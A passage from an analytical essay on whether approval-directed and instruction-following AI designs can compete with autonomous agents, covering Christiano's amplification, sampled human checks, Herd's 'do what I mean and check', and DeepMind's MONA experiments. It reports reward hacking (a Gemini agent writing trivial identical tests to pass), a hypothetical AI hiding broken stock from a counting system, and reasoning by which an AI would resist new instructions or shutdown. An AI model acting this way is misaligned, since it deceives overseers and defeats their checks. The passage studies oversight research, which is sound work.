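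An approval-directed agent can also learn by trial and reward, as its rivals do, with the overseer's rating as the reward, and that rating can take results into account. In a discussion on Arbital, a site for technical explanations, Christiano gave the example of a user who tells an AI to paint all the cars pink. The AI treats the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would consider how well each step gets cars painted and whether it has huge side effects. In *Approval directed agents*, he expected approval-directed behavior to have the benefits of goal-directed behavior in most situations. The exceptions would presumably be situations where the overseer cannot tell which steps lead to good results.

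### How a person can oversee a faster AI

Christiano begins his answer to the problem of speed with his counterfactual scheme, in which the AI acts on the ratings it predicts a person would give, and the person actually rates only a few of its decisions, chosen at random. The person's time no longer limits the AI's speed, but the AI's actions are still only as good as the judgment it has learned to predict.

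ALBA, a design that Christiano published early in 2016, was an attempt to improve that judgment. First, a person oversees a weak but fast AI, which learns to act as the person would want. In the next step, called amplification, the person works with many copies of this AI, dividing a hard question into easier ones and combining the copies' answers. This team is slower than the AI but more capable than the AI or the person alone. In the step called distillation, the team oversees the training of a second AI, which learns to give the same kind of answers faster. The person then works with copies of the second AI to train a third, and so on. Christiano later called the general method iterated distillation and amplification.

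Suppose a person has to decide whether their company should sign a supply contract. They might ask one copy of the AI what each clause commits the company to, another how the supplier has treated its other customers, and a third what similar contracts cost. After seeing many such cases, the next AI can recommend within seconds whether to sign. In the following round, the person can ask ten copies of this better AI about the company's whole purchasing strategy.

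If the person always spends an hour on a question and consults ten copies, the amount of thought behind each answer grows quickly:

| Round | What the new AI learns from | Hours of human-level thought behind each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person alone | 1 |
| 2 | A person with ten copies of the first AI | 11 |
| 3 | A person with ten copies of the second AI | 111 |
| 4 | A person with ten copies of the third AI | 1,111 |

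The real person still spends only one hour on each example. If every round takes 5,000 examples, the four rounds take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work for one person. At $60 an hour, that costs $1.2 million, which is little for a product with many customers. The finished AI doesn't have to repeat this work when it acts.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, improved in a similar way. Its neural network suggested moves almost instantly, and a search that used the network to look ahead found better ones. DeepMind trained the network to suggest the moves that the search had found, which made the next search better. But Go also has a definite winner, so the result of each game corrected the program's judgment. A recommendation about purchasing strategy produces no such definite result, or at least none for several years.

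Christiano's method therefore depends heavily on the overseer. Issa Rice writes in *Possibility of act-based agents*, a set of notes on this debate, that the overseer is meant to be much smarter than the AI it trains, which makes problems easier to detect. Amplification has to maintain that lead in every round.

### One check in 5,000 actions

Christiano wrote that developers would ideally create the training data in advance, so that the AI would not need access to people while it ran. He was not certain this was possible but found it plausible. He also doubted that it was necessary, as long as owners could accept an oversight overhead of less than 1%.

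Suppose an AI takes an action every 0.6 seconds, and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. In 50 minutes, the AI takes 5,000 actions. If it waits for one check in that time, it loses 30 seconds, or 1% of its time. At that rate, one full-time reviewer could oversee a hundred such AIs. Checking all 5,000 actions of a single AI would take a person nearly 42 hours.

A check can add a much larger percentage to the cost than to the time, though. At $60 an hour, the 30-second check costs 50 cents. If the AI costs $3 an hour to run, its 50 minutes of work cost $2.50, so a check that adds 1% to the time adds 20% to the cost. Under the counterfactual scheme, the AI does not wait for the check, but the company still has to pay the reviewer. To keep the extra cost to 1%, the company could afford only one check in 100,000 actions, which is the 0.001% rate in Christiano's example.

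The burden also grows as the AI improves. If the AI becomes ten times faster and still waits for one check in 5,000 actions, the delay rises from 1% to 10%, because the human check limits the overall speed-up, as in Amdahl's law. If the AI does the same work at a tenth of the cost, checking costs twice as much as the work. A company that limits the added delay or cost to a fixed percentage will have to check a smaller share of actions with each generation of AI.

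Random checks at this rate directly prevent almost no bad actions. Each bad action has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being reviewed by a person, so about 5,000 pass for each one caught. If each costs the company a dollar, the company can treat the loss as an expense. If each costs $10,000, the company will lose about $50 million, on average, by the time a reviewer sees one.

The main purpose of the checks is to teach the AI. Suppose a company's AIs take a million actions a day, and reviewers check 200 of them, which takes 100 minutes. If 1% of the actions are bad, the reviewers see about two bad ones a day, and training can soon begin to correct the fault. If only one action in 100,000 is bad, the reviewers see about one bad action every 500 days. Checking less than 1% of actions can therefore be enough for common faults that do little damage, but not for rare ones that do a great deal.

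A company could catch more bad actions in the same hundred minutes by choosing which actions to check. Suppose 100 of the day's million actions are bad. Checking 200 a day at random catches one bad action every fifty days. If a screening program ranks the actions by risk and half of the bad ones are among the top 200, the reviewers catch fifty a day. Christiano relied on a similar idea when he wrote that an AI could pass unclear cases to the actual humans. Dai asked how an AI with poor philosophical judgment would know which cases to pass on, since most people don't notice philosophical problems themselves. He accepted that developers might teach it to recognize known philosophical problems, but not ones that nobody has thought of yet.

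Christiano compared such an AI to an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks a hundred times faster than he does. He thought the employee would still understand how to defer to him. But answering its questions would take a long time relative to the employee's speed, and he would often have to let it act on rough guesses about his views. (A question that takes him an hour holds up the employee for the equivalent of a hundred hours.) The harm from these guesses would depend on how much the right answer mattered in the short term.

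Reviewers could also check larger units of work. Rice notes that whether it is safe to judge actions one at a time seems to depend on what counts as a single action, and that Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as one. If a person can check a group of 100 steps in five minutes, the 1% budget covers one group in 500, so the reviewer sees one step in 500 instead of one in 5,000. Larger units can also reveal harm that no single step shows, such as a payment split into small parts to stay under a limit. But a reviewer who spends three seconds on each step may miss a subtle mistake.

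### The merger offer

Dai's best example is a decision too important for the AI to make alone and too urgent to wait for a person. An owner's AI receives a message from a trading partner proposing that the two owners merge their AI systems and share resources, since a larger system would be more efficient. The message contains a new AI design and a scheme for controlling it, with arguments that the design is safer and that it divides control fairly between the owners according to their current bargaining power.

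The message also claims that every second of hesitation hurts the owner. The owner's AI is falling behind in technology and scale, so the owner's bargaining power is dropping. The drop seems slow to the AI, which thinks very fast, but quick to the owner. The AI can't find an obvious flaw in the proposal, but it doesn't know whether the owner would consider the deal fair after long reflection or whether the new system would preserve the owner's real values, and it can't evaluate some of the arguments. It asks the owner for guidance and warns against reading those arguments directly, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might manipulate a reader.

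The force of Dai's example depends on numbers he did not give. Suppose the two sides start with equal strength and would split the merged system in proportion to their strength when they sign. The owner deliberates for a week without growing, while the partner keeps growing.

| Time in which the partner's strength doubles | Owner's share after a week |
|---|---|
| A year | 49.7% |
| A month | 46.0% |
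| A day | 0.8% |

An owner can take a week to think without losing much if the partner doubles its strength every year, and probably if it does so every month. If it doubles daily, a week's delay loses the owner nearly everything, but an hour's delay loses less than one percentage point and a second's delay almost nothing. The claim about seconds would be true only in an economy that grew far faster than that, and it comes from someone who wants the owner to sign. An owner could refuse any offer that doesn't leave time to consider it, which would protect them from ordinary high-pressure selling. But if the claim were true, refusing would leave them further behind.

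Christiano's reply depends on what the AI can learn. If the best available systems can learn good enough answers to the questions that such an offer raises, people need to give their judgment only during training. For example, a developer could invent 2,000 merger offers and have a team spend forty hours on each. A customer's AI could then respond to a real offer in seconds. The 80,000 hours of work would cost $4.8 million at $60 an hour, or $48 per customer if the developer had 100,000 customers. An owner who prepared alone would have to pay the full $4.8 million, so this approach favors large developers.

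Christiano accepted that the time pressure is harder to avoid if the AI can't learn the answers, but he thought it would then be hard to avoid by any mechanism. If people are better at training AI than at writing rules for philosophical reasoning by hand, and even a trained AI fails at philosophy, nobody will be able to build one that succeeds, so an autonomous agent would understand the offer no better than an act-based one.

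This is a good answer to someone who thinks an autonomous agent would decide correctly and faster. But it does not show that the careful owner keeps up, because an owner can also decide quickly by not caring whether the answer is right. Suppose 100 careless owners accept such offers immediately, and 60 lose everything while the other 40 triple their resources. Together, they have 1.2 times what they started with, whereas 100 careful owners who lost 8% while they deliberated have 0.92 times theirs. The most powerful owners are then all careless. The careful owners could avoid this if they could always use some version of a successful rival's strategy, which Christiano later called the strategy-stealing assumption.

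Christiano treated the merger offer as a new point. He had thought of bargaining only as a source of possible gains, not as a competitive advantage for rivals, so he had assumed a philosophical mistake could hurt an owner no more than using a weaker bargaining method would. He still didn't think the harm was large, but he wanted to think about it more.

He also expected such decisions to come late. When Dai asked how soon after the development of AI people would face philosophical questions they had to get right, his best guess, which he later called pretty wild, was that they could first do as much thinking as present-day humanity does in many centuries. He equated 200 years of such thinking with perhaps five to ten doublings of the economy. But if AI systems do most of the thinking, at a hundred times the present rate, 200 years of it would take only two years, and the people in charge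 would have only that long to consider anything themselves.

Christiano conceded that dependence on people would become a problem if the competition went on long enough, but said it would develop slowly enough for a superintelligent civilization to deal with it at its leisure. This brings the dispute back to whether his method can produce systems that are intelligent enough in the first place.

### Doubts about amplification

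Yudkowsky published a long critique of amplification in 2018. He doubted that people could reach arbitrarily high levels of ability by combining enough limited agents. He asked how agents that understand only arithmetic could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method of training neural networks. A thousand of them can add a thousand columns of numbers at once, but it is not obvious that any way of organizing them would produce the idea. Christiano replied that their disagreement was empirical and that he hoped experiments would resolve it.

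Yudkowsky also argued that an exact imitation of a person would be harder to build than a superintelligence, and that even a slightly inexact one would bring back the dangers that imitation was meant to avoid. If he is right, a project that waits for exact imitation will finish after its less careful competitors. Christiano answered that he did not need exact imitation, because a stronger overseer and training against rare failures could deal with the imperfections. This avoids the delay, but it makes safety depend on how well the overseer and the training catch errors.

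Suppose the first AI answers 98% of questions correctly, and a person needs ten correct answers from it to solve a larger problem. If the person can't spot mistakes, all ten are right 82% of the time. A second AI that copies this team of person and AI with 98% accuracy is right 80% of the time. In the next round, a person who needs ten correct answers from the second AI gets them only 11% of the time. The team can reduce errors by asking three copies of the AI each question and taking the majority answer. If the copies make mistakes independently, the chance of ten correct answers in the first round rises to nearly 99%. But copies of one AI tend to make the same mistakes, which voting doesn't fix.

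Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed on Arbital about how far to rely on learning. Christiano wanted to turn as many problems as possible into learning problems, then find out by experiment which were hard. He pointed out that hand-written rules had a poor record against systems that learned. Yudkowsky worried that the experiments might not settle the question in time. A simple system could learn a concept perfectly because its test problems were just like its training problems, while the decisions that mattered most would be quite different. The merger offer would be such a decision if it came from an AI more capable than any the developers had used to write their 2,000 practice offers.

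In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, tried to separate approval-directed agents from amplification. He still finds the agents promising but has never thought that amplification methods would work very well. He thinks the systems those methods produce would be too weak to cause or prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence, and would matter only as part of the background, as search engines do.

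Byrnes sees two obstacles to having a person evaluate an AI's plans. The first is that there would be too many plans. A person considers several every second on an ordinary day, and useful AI would do many years' worth of such thinking, so he expects billions or trillions of evaluations. At 30 seconds each, a billion would take more than 4,000 years of full-time work. The second is that a person may be unable to inspect even one plan, because the AI forms it in terms that people can't read.

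Christiano's random checks deal with much of the first difficulty. Checking one in 5,000 would reduce the billion evaluations to about ten months of work for one person, although a trillion would still take more than 800 years. A learned substitute for the overseer has to make all the other evaluations, and Byrnes asks what happens when its judgments differ from the real person's. Checking more plans would reveal the difference sooner but add overhead.

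His other obstacle is an alignment tax, since the AI can only use what its overseer knows. If a person judges an AI by its results, the AI can follow an idea the person has never heard of, because the person can assess the outcome. In an approval-directed agent, the learned substitute for the overseer judges the idea while the AI is still considering it. Byrnes imagines an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology that considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The present overseer doesn't know what this means, so an accurate imitation of the overseer can't judge it either. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* argues more generally that designs that remove part of an AI's agency can fail if nobody can separate that part from the others in practice.

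Christiano's answer to this was amplification, which would give the overseer many AI assistants, some of which could explain the new idea. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that a simulated person understands well enough to repeat the experiments. The reader argued that if the idea is sound, the AI must have built it from other ideas that are hopefully easier to understand. That would allow a good deal of new science, but the explanations would still take time to produce, and a rival that skipped them could test more ideas.

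The same reader doubted the claim that systems trained by amplification could never reach superintelligence, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. That result is a reason to distrust confident claims about what language models cannot do. But it is weak evidence about amplification itself, since the leading models also learn from automatic checks of their answers.

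Byrnes looks for a different solution in human pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex is proud of being honest. Alex wants Hugh's approval but doesn't want to get it by tricking him, because when he considers such a plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. Byrnes thinks the human brain has an innate reward for this kind of imagined approval. People motivated by it can still be extremely capable, so he concludes that this motivation is compatible with powerful general intelligence.

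In a reply to a reader, he describes a string theorist whose conduct depends partly on whether an admired religious or fictional figure would approve. The figure can't evaluate string theory, but doesn't need to. An AI with a similar motive might be honest and obedient with people while using technical ideas they couldn't judge, which would avoid much of the alignment tax. It would also give up some of the protection Christiano wanted, because nobody would judge whether those ideas were good.

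Byrnes does not claim to have a plan for building such an AI, and says he doesn't know whether this approach solves either of his two problems. One reader objected that if the imagined approval departs from what is good, no feedback will correct it. The reader also doubted that humans are as strong evidence for the approach as Byrnes hopes, since their limited intelligence may be part of what keeps them safe. If a developer limited an AI's intelligence in the same way, a competitor would soon copy the design and remove the limit.

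## How proponents of instruction-following answer the objection

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in neuroscience, accepts Gwern's conclusion that people will turn tools into agents. He adds that agents are useful because an AI that sets itself subgoals can work backward from a result to the steps that produce it, and can split a hard problem into easier parts. He expects owners to tell a tool to use itself once it is clever enough to do so. In 2024 he therefore proposed an agent whose main goal is to follow the instructions of its principal, the person or group in charge of it.

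Herd thought that pausing AI development would probably be wiser than building an instruction-following agent. But he argued that developers would try to build one anyway, and that it was a better bet than value alignment, which means giving an AI good values and letting it act on them. Most of his argument is about that comparison, though some of it answers the competitiveness objection directly. Readers have to infer other answers from what Herd and his allies say about safety and markets.

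His most direct answer was about speed. He admitted that keeping a person in the loop sounds hopeless if the AI thinks millions of times faster than people. But he expected AI to take months or years to get from nearly human to superhuman ability, and he thought people could keep supervising it for a significant part of that time by leaving more and more of the detail to the AI.

### Do what I mean and check

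Herd calls his method "do what I mean and check". In one of his examples, a boss tells an AI to start a European division. The AI would first say how it interprets the instruction, perhaps as a small sales office by next summer, in case the boss had a factory in mind. Next, it would predict the results of the main ways of doing this. One plan might use up the company's cash, and another might tie the company to a single partner for ten years. The AI would describe which opportunities each plan opens and closes, and ask which plan the boss prefers. Then it would start signing leases and hiring people, and ask again before any major step that the boss might not want.

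Herd compares an instruction-following AI to a good employee. An employee preparing a set of reports for the first time will confirm which reports the boss wants, where the figures will come from and when they will be ready. An employee told to raise sales of one product won't do it by taking customers from another. Herd also imagines an employee who is quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation. The employee still asks before arranging a month's cover, because the boss would probably dislike having someone else make that decision. The AI should therefore ask when it is unsure what the boss meant, and also when it is sure what the boss would enjoy but hasn't been told to provide it.

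Herd gives no formula for how much doubt justifies a question. A simple rule would be to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the AI has misunderstood, L is the loss if it acts on the misunderstanding, and c is the cost of interrupting someone and waiting for an answer. Suppose an interruption costs $25. A 2% chance of wasting $500 on the wrong desks is an expected loss of $10, so the AI should order the desks. A 2% chance of wasting $50,000 on the wrong lease is an expected loss of $1,000, so it should ask. The rule fails when the AI is confident and wrong, because it then sets p close to zero and carries on.

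The principal can also adjust how often the AI asks. In the discussion of his *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd suggests a standing instruction to "check carefully about what I meant before doing anything I might hate".

### How much of the delay is left

Under this method, a person approves a task and a few major steps instead of every action, which removes most of the delay. In the earlier example of 100 actions with 30-second approvals, the task takes an hour if a person approves every action. If the person spends a minute confirming the instruction and then approves only the two most important steps, it takes twelve minutes, compared with ten for an AI that never asks. Herd does not make this calculation, but it is probably his proposal's best answer to the objection.

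Amdahl's law still applies to the remaining two minutes. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the supervised task takes just over two minutes, while the unsupervised one takes six seconds. The same thing happens with longer jobs, such as a week-long job on which an agent works day and night but loses an hour whenever it stops to ask a question.

| Speed of the AI | Time to do the work | Delay from 16 questions | Questions it can ask within a 10% delay |
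|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 7 days | 10% | 16 |
| 10 times faster | 17 hours | 95% | 1 |
| 100 times faster | 1 hour 41 minutes | 952% | 0 |

At its present speed, this agent can ask one question roughly every ten hours without delaying the job by more than 10%. Once it is ten times faster, it can ask only one question in the whole job within the same limit.

An agent can reduce the delay by working on something else while it waits. If it can do this for twelve of the sixteen questions, it loses only four hours. It can also ask as many questions as possible at the start, although some doubts will arise only once the work is under way. Herd proposes that people supervise at a higher level as the AI improves. This keeps the delay down because people make fewer decisions, so the agent's behavior between questions matters more.

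### An agent that works alone for a week

An agent can have an overseer, in Christiano's sense, even when no one is watching it. An agent told to work alone for a week still has an overseer if it chooses each step by predicting what that person would approve of. If it instead takes whatever steps will finish the job, its overseer has approved the job but not the agent's methods.

Herd's agent seems to fall between these cases. Following instructions is its top-level goal, and everything else is a subgoal. The principal decides what the job is, sets limits such as a ban on lying, and answers the agent's questions. Otherwise, the agent chooses steps because they work. If told to cut a factory's shipping costs, it may use a routing method that nobody at the company could have assessed.

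This gives instruction-following a large advantage over approval-directed designs, which Christiano conceded have only as much foresight as the user. Boaz Barak, who by then also worked at OpenAI, treats intelligence and obedience as independent in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). He thinks a perfectly obedient AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, or cure cancer, even if its owner could not plan the work. Because nobody would have judged the steps in advance, he also wants people to be able to question the AI about its reasoning, actions and choices in as much detail as they like, and get faithful answers. He believes researchers can build AI like this, but says he does not defend that belief in the essay.

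The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly writes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the goal is roughly to build AI that follows our instructions in safe ways. He thinks this leaves much more room for error than building AI with long-term goals that it pursues extremely hard, and he would mostly like to avoid giving AI such goals. A week's job fits this approach easily, but an instruction to make a company the market leader within ten years is a harder case, because the agent would have to pursue a distant result through thousands of decisions that nobody had foreseen.

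One reader asked Herd whether a person could instruct a superintelligent AI to "take autonomous action to do the right thing" and never need to speak to it again. Herd replied that he had in mind systems capable of "unlimited autonomy". If developers got it right enough, he said, instruction-following would develop smoothly into value alignment plus corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down). He added that the question was how the AI would understand "the right thing".

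An obedient agent can therefore be as fast as any other if its owner tells it not to ask for approval, although Herd does not put it this way. But an owner who does this to keep up with competitors gives up most of the checking that was supposed to make the design safe.

Misunderstandings also accumulate when the agent works alone. Herd estimated in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. If an agent faces twenty ambiguous decisions in a week and interprets each correctly 90% of the time, it has a 12% chance of getting them all right. At 99%, the chance is 82%. Better models can therefore work alone for longer, but owners will be tempted to give them longer jobs.

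### Who wants an obedient AI

Barak expects obedient AI to account for most of the computing power people use to run AI in the first years or decades of very capable systems, "for both commercial and cultural reasons", which he does not specify. Matthew Barnett, replying to Herd, gave a commercial reason. He imagined a version of GPT-4 that did whatever was best for humanity instead of helping the customer. He thought most chatbot customers would not pay for such a model because they want help with their own aims.

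Another reader objected that people happily use search engines that filter out pornography, pirated films and racist material, regardless of what the user prefers. Barnett answered that these rules restrict the service without changing its purpose, since Google still usually gives people the results they want.

Herd puts more weight on the developers. Instruction-following lets them stay in control of a very capable AI, so they have a reason to choose it even if customers don't care. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Do We Want Obedience or Alignment?*, argues against obedience but sees opinion moving toward it. He attributes this partly to commercial use and partly to a reaction against earlier chatbots, which he found censorious and condescending.

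These are good reasons to expect that an AI with its own ideas about how to improve the world would sell badly, but much weaker reasons to expect that customers will pay for checking. Someone who wants an assistant that does what it is told may also want one that never interrupts, and such an assistant is both obedient and autonomous. The commercial argument therefore supports "do what I mean", but "and check" has to be justified by its own benefits.

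AI that depends on human approval will sometimes compete with autonomous agents. One of Herd's readers complained that AI often did the wrong thing on coding tasks instead of asking for clarification, which left users to guess how much to explain. The reader expected commercial pressure for AI that checks with users. That pressure is most likely where answering a question takes much less time than fixing a mistake.

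A different reader doubted that customers would always want obedient AI. This reader expected people buying digital companions, assistants and creative partners to want AI that is more human and more self-motivated, and that offers ideas and conversation spontaneously. Some would want a partner rather than a servant. Developers would meet this demand by letting AI train itself, play against itself and even do something like daydreaming, without a person in the loop. The company that managed this would gain market share in these areas, but its AI would be less corrigible than AI that follows instructions.

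Herd's other comments suggest an answer about AI companions. He expects the developer to be the principal and to instruct the AI to serve customers within certain limits. The developer could tell a companion to start conversations, disagree with its user and suggest projects of its own. Customers could then enjoy its apparent independence, and it would still stop when the developer told it to.

The point about self-training is harder to answer. A system that keeps learning without supervision might eventually do better work at a lower cost, and Herd himself thinks memory is so useful that developers will probably include it in advanced AI. He also expects memory to change what the AI is trying to do, because a system that can reason about its goals and remember its conclusions may interpret those goals differently over time.

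Barak's argument does not require obedient AI to win every market, because he thinks the world can cope with some AI that is disobedient or serves bad people. This is provided that systems that obey responsible people have the vast majority of the computing power for running AI, and that people work to give defenders an advantage over attackers. If obedient AI had 95% of the computing power and supervision wasted a fifth of it, obedient AI would still do 94% of the useful work. But his answer works only while the unsupervised part does not grow much faster than the rest. If obedient AI's computing power doubled every year while the other 5% tripled, the two would be equal after a little more than seven years.

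### What obedience costs to build

Developers already train their models to follow instructions. Herd thinks this may be the strongest factor in their training, since a company probably would not release a model that often ignored its users. He also says that developers could add safeguards, such as independent reviews of what the AI does and thinks, at a low alignment tax. One can infer that if every company has to make its AI obedient in order to sell it, doing so does not put the careful ones at a disadvantage.

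However, customers may accept less reliable obedience than safety requires. Herd wrote in 2025 that models rarely failed to follow instructions, but that even one failure in a thousand would be far too many for safety. At that rate, an agent that follows 1,000 instructions has a 63% chance of failing at least once. Buyers may accept this if most failures only waste a few minutes. Herd hopes that agents can be built to catch some of their own errors, but a company that wants its agents to be far more reliable than customers demand will have to pay for the extra reliability.

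Nobody knows how much that would be. Barak compares the problem to cryptography, where making a key slightly longer multiplies the work an attacker has to do. If alignment is similar, and each additional unit of testing halves the failure rate, then ten more units, which a company could easily afford, would reduce the rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million. But if failures fall only with the square of the resources a developer spends, the same improvement takes about 32 times the resources, which might ruin the company.

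Barak thinks market pressure alone will not produce enough investment in safety, because companies compete to be first and rare disasters can take a long time to appear. He recalls in the discussion of *Machines of Faithful Obedience* that Microsoft made security its highest priority only after huge scandals. He also says there that people could tolerate many AI failures in 2025 because they mostly used AI in chats or for separate coding tasks, where a human saw the output and was responsible for the result. He did not expect this to last long. For high-stakes decisions, he wants to keep people in the loop and make sure they do more than rubber-stamp the AI's proposals. He therefore accepts some of the delay that Gwern and Dai thought would be fatal.

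Barak is optimistic about how well obedient AI can compete because he thinks developers will have to learn how to train AI on tasks too hard for people to supervise before they can build superhuman systems. Following instructions in complex situations is one such task. One reader replied that AI might instead become superhuman by transferring skills from easier tasks or by learning from flawed feedback, and that developers could then sell a very capable AI without knowing how to make it reliably obedient. Barak agreed that his essay did not justify his optimism, and said he hoped for evidence from experiments.

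### What Herd conceded in 2025

By 2025, Herd considered instruction-following harder than he had first thought, but also more likely to be tried. He still believed it was probably easier than value alignment.

An AI trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist the next one. If someone tells it to fetch coffee and then changes their mind, it cannot complete the task, so a capable AI that cares most about its current task will try to prevent the change. Herd would have the AI care more about future instructions than about its present task, but this gives it a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot follow instructions once it has been shut down. He therefore suggests a ranked list in which the AI must first shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, and only then pursue its task. He says this is uncomfortably like a clumsy hack, though one that developers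 might well try.

Barak doubted the problem was serious and expected AI assistants to have enough common sense not to kill someone who had asked for coffee. Herd replied that an AI might understand common sense without being guided by it, especially once it can reason more deeply than people. He said he was "increasingly concerned that it's not that easy".

Jailbreaking, in which users word requests to get around an AI's restrictions, is another problem. Training that emphasizes obedience could make an AI more likely to obey a stranger who has found the right wording. Herd suggests having a second system watch for such requests and giving fewer people access to the most powerful AI. But a company that sells to fewer people earns less money to develop its next model. It is also unclear whom the AI should ask when its principal is missing, or when a group in charge gives conflicting answers.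 In either case, a "check" could hold up the work indefinitely.

Developers also train AI to refuse harmful requests and to solve difficult problems. Herd worries that these aims will combine with obedience in unpredictable ways, particularly in a system with memory. One reader argued that refusals were only a reflex and that AI would soon have to weigh how a request would affect other people, which requires a good grasp of human values. Herd agreed that developers might mix the two approaches. He still worries that if many people had obedient and very powerful AI, they would turn it against each other.

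Herd calls instruction-following a "poor man's corrigibility" and thinks Max Harms's *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, which proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, is probably better. Harms's proposal avoids the problems of resisting new instructions and mixing several aims, but not jailbreaking or rivalry among owners. To adopt it, though, developers would have to replace the training goals they already use, and Herd doubts that they will.

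Harms's agent may also respond faster in an emergency. According to a reader who compared the two proposals, Herd's agent does not react to dangers that arise too quickly for its principal to instruct it, while Harms's guesses what the principal would want. If a cyberattack were over in ten minutes, for example, Harms's agent could defend the company while Herd's waited for a reply. The reader preferred Harms's design for conflicts between AI systems at a critical time. Herd's agent could do as well if its principal had told it in advance to repel attacks, but this helps only with dangers the principal has thought of.

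### When the principal is the weak point

Steven Byrnes, who hopes to build an AI motivated by something like human pride, has a different worry about instruction-following. In a reply to Herd, he argued that defending the world against out-of-control AI will require drastic, unpleasant actions that violate ordinary norms. An obedient AI could recommend such an action, but the person in charge would have to be willing to hear the advice and give the order. An AI that cared deeply about people could act without asking permission. Byrnes leaned toward this second kind more than Herd did. He was very uncertain, though, and wanted research on both.

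Herd said he too would far prefer such an AI if researchers could make it safe. But he saw no better option than obedience, and doubted that the people who built a very powerful AI would give up control of it. If Byrnes is right, an obedient AI could lose to a ruthless rival even if its principal answered every question instantly, because the principal might answer wrongly.

Millidge worries more about what the principal would do with so much power. He thinks the best argument for obedience is that it reduces the problem of controlling AI to the familiar one of controlling people. Laws and customs handle this fairly well as long as nobody is more powerful than everyone else combined. He is deeply pessimistic about what would happen if one person or a small group controlled a superintelligent AI, partly because the people who reach such positions tend to be ambitious and good at accumulating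 power. He would prefer developers to train AI on a constitution, a written set of values that the public could read and help shape. In *Beren's essay on obedience and alignment*, the person who reposted his essay objects that people may later discover the values were badly chosen, and would then need an AI that let them change them.

This alternative would do little for an owner worried about speed. Millidge suggests that the AI could pause for clarification whenever it was even slightly uncertain, let anyone dealing with it veto its actions, and refuse instructions without actively fighting them. Given a 2% chance of a mistake, such an AI would stop to ask before ordering the $500 desks, while one that followed the rule p × L > c would order them.

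## Whether training on human approval makes weaker agents than training on outcomes

An agent that predicts its overseer's approval can act as fast as an autonomous one, so the objection must be to the quality of its decisions. Byrnes expects such an agent to miss any plan that its overseer does not understand. An agent trained on outcomes is rewarded for any plan that works, even if nobody can explain it. Gwern's argument that systems become more intelligent by acting and learning from the results also suggests that training on approval makes weaker agents. Experiments since 2025 give some idea of how much this difference in training matters.

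### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Suppose a company trains an AI to run a warehouse. The AI chooses a layout and ships orders for a month, and then a counting system reports the profit. The overseer is an experienced manager who can forecast the profit from a layout before anyone tries it.

| Layout | Manager's forecast | Measured profit | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual one | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
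| One that looks chaotic but speeds up packing | $80,000 | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| One that hides broken stock from the counting system | $70,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 |

If the company trains the AI on measured profit, the AI learns to hide broken stock, and the company actually earns $60,000. If the company trains it on the manager's forecasts, the AI chooses the usual layout, and the company earns $100,000. But if a rival has a counting system that detects broken stock, training on profit leads the rival's AI to the chaotic layout, and the rival earns $30,000 more than the company that relied on its manager.

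In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent is in situation sₜ at step t, and training pushes it toward the action aₜ that maximizes

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward for a single step, and the sum runs to the end of the task. E is the average over what might happen if the agent keeps acting as usual, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Choosing a layout earns no immediate reward, but the sum for that choice includes the month's profit.

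Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a different objective, which they tested at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It drops all the later rewards and adds a forecast, so that training pushes the agent toward the action that maximizes

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

The reward rᴵ is for what the action achieves immediately. The approval rᴬ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. For the warehouse layout, rᴵ is zero and rᴬ is the manager's forecast. Training then gives the agent no reason to set up a reward it will collect later, unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

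This is the closest anyone has come to testing Christiano's approval-directed agent, which the paper cites as a similar idea. The method has also been called process supervision. The research organization Ought argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that developers should supervise a system's reasoning steps directly, partly because many tasks, such as long-range forecasting, have no outcomes to train on. Researchers then tried rating each step of a model's solutions to math problems. "Process supervision" now means any training that rates individual steps, even if the developer trains the agent to maximize the sum of the ratings. Maximizing the sum is ordinary reinforcement learning, because a later reward can make up for a low rating on an odd earlier step.

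### What the agents learned

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. They gave both agents the same rewards in each comparison and changed only whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

The first environment is a programming exercise. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a problem, writes ten tests that a correct program should pass, and then writes the program. Another copy of the model rates the tests for correctness, but it isn't told to check whether they cover the whole problem. The agent earns a reward when its program passes its own tests. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, an agent that had to sort a list of numbers wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.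 It earned less reward during training but did better on a separate set of good tests that neither agent had seen.

It is not obvious why MONA prevented this, since an easy test can be just as correct as a hard one. When Filan (2025) raised this point in an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, Lindner said the model that rated the tests probably also slightly preferred thorough ones, as a human would. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone. If Lindner is right, the result depends on an overseer that slightly disfavors ten identical tests, but the overseer doesn't need to work out what the agent is planning.

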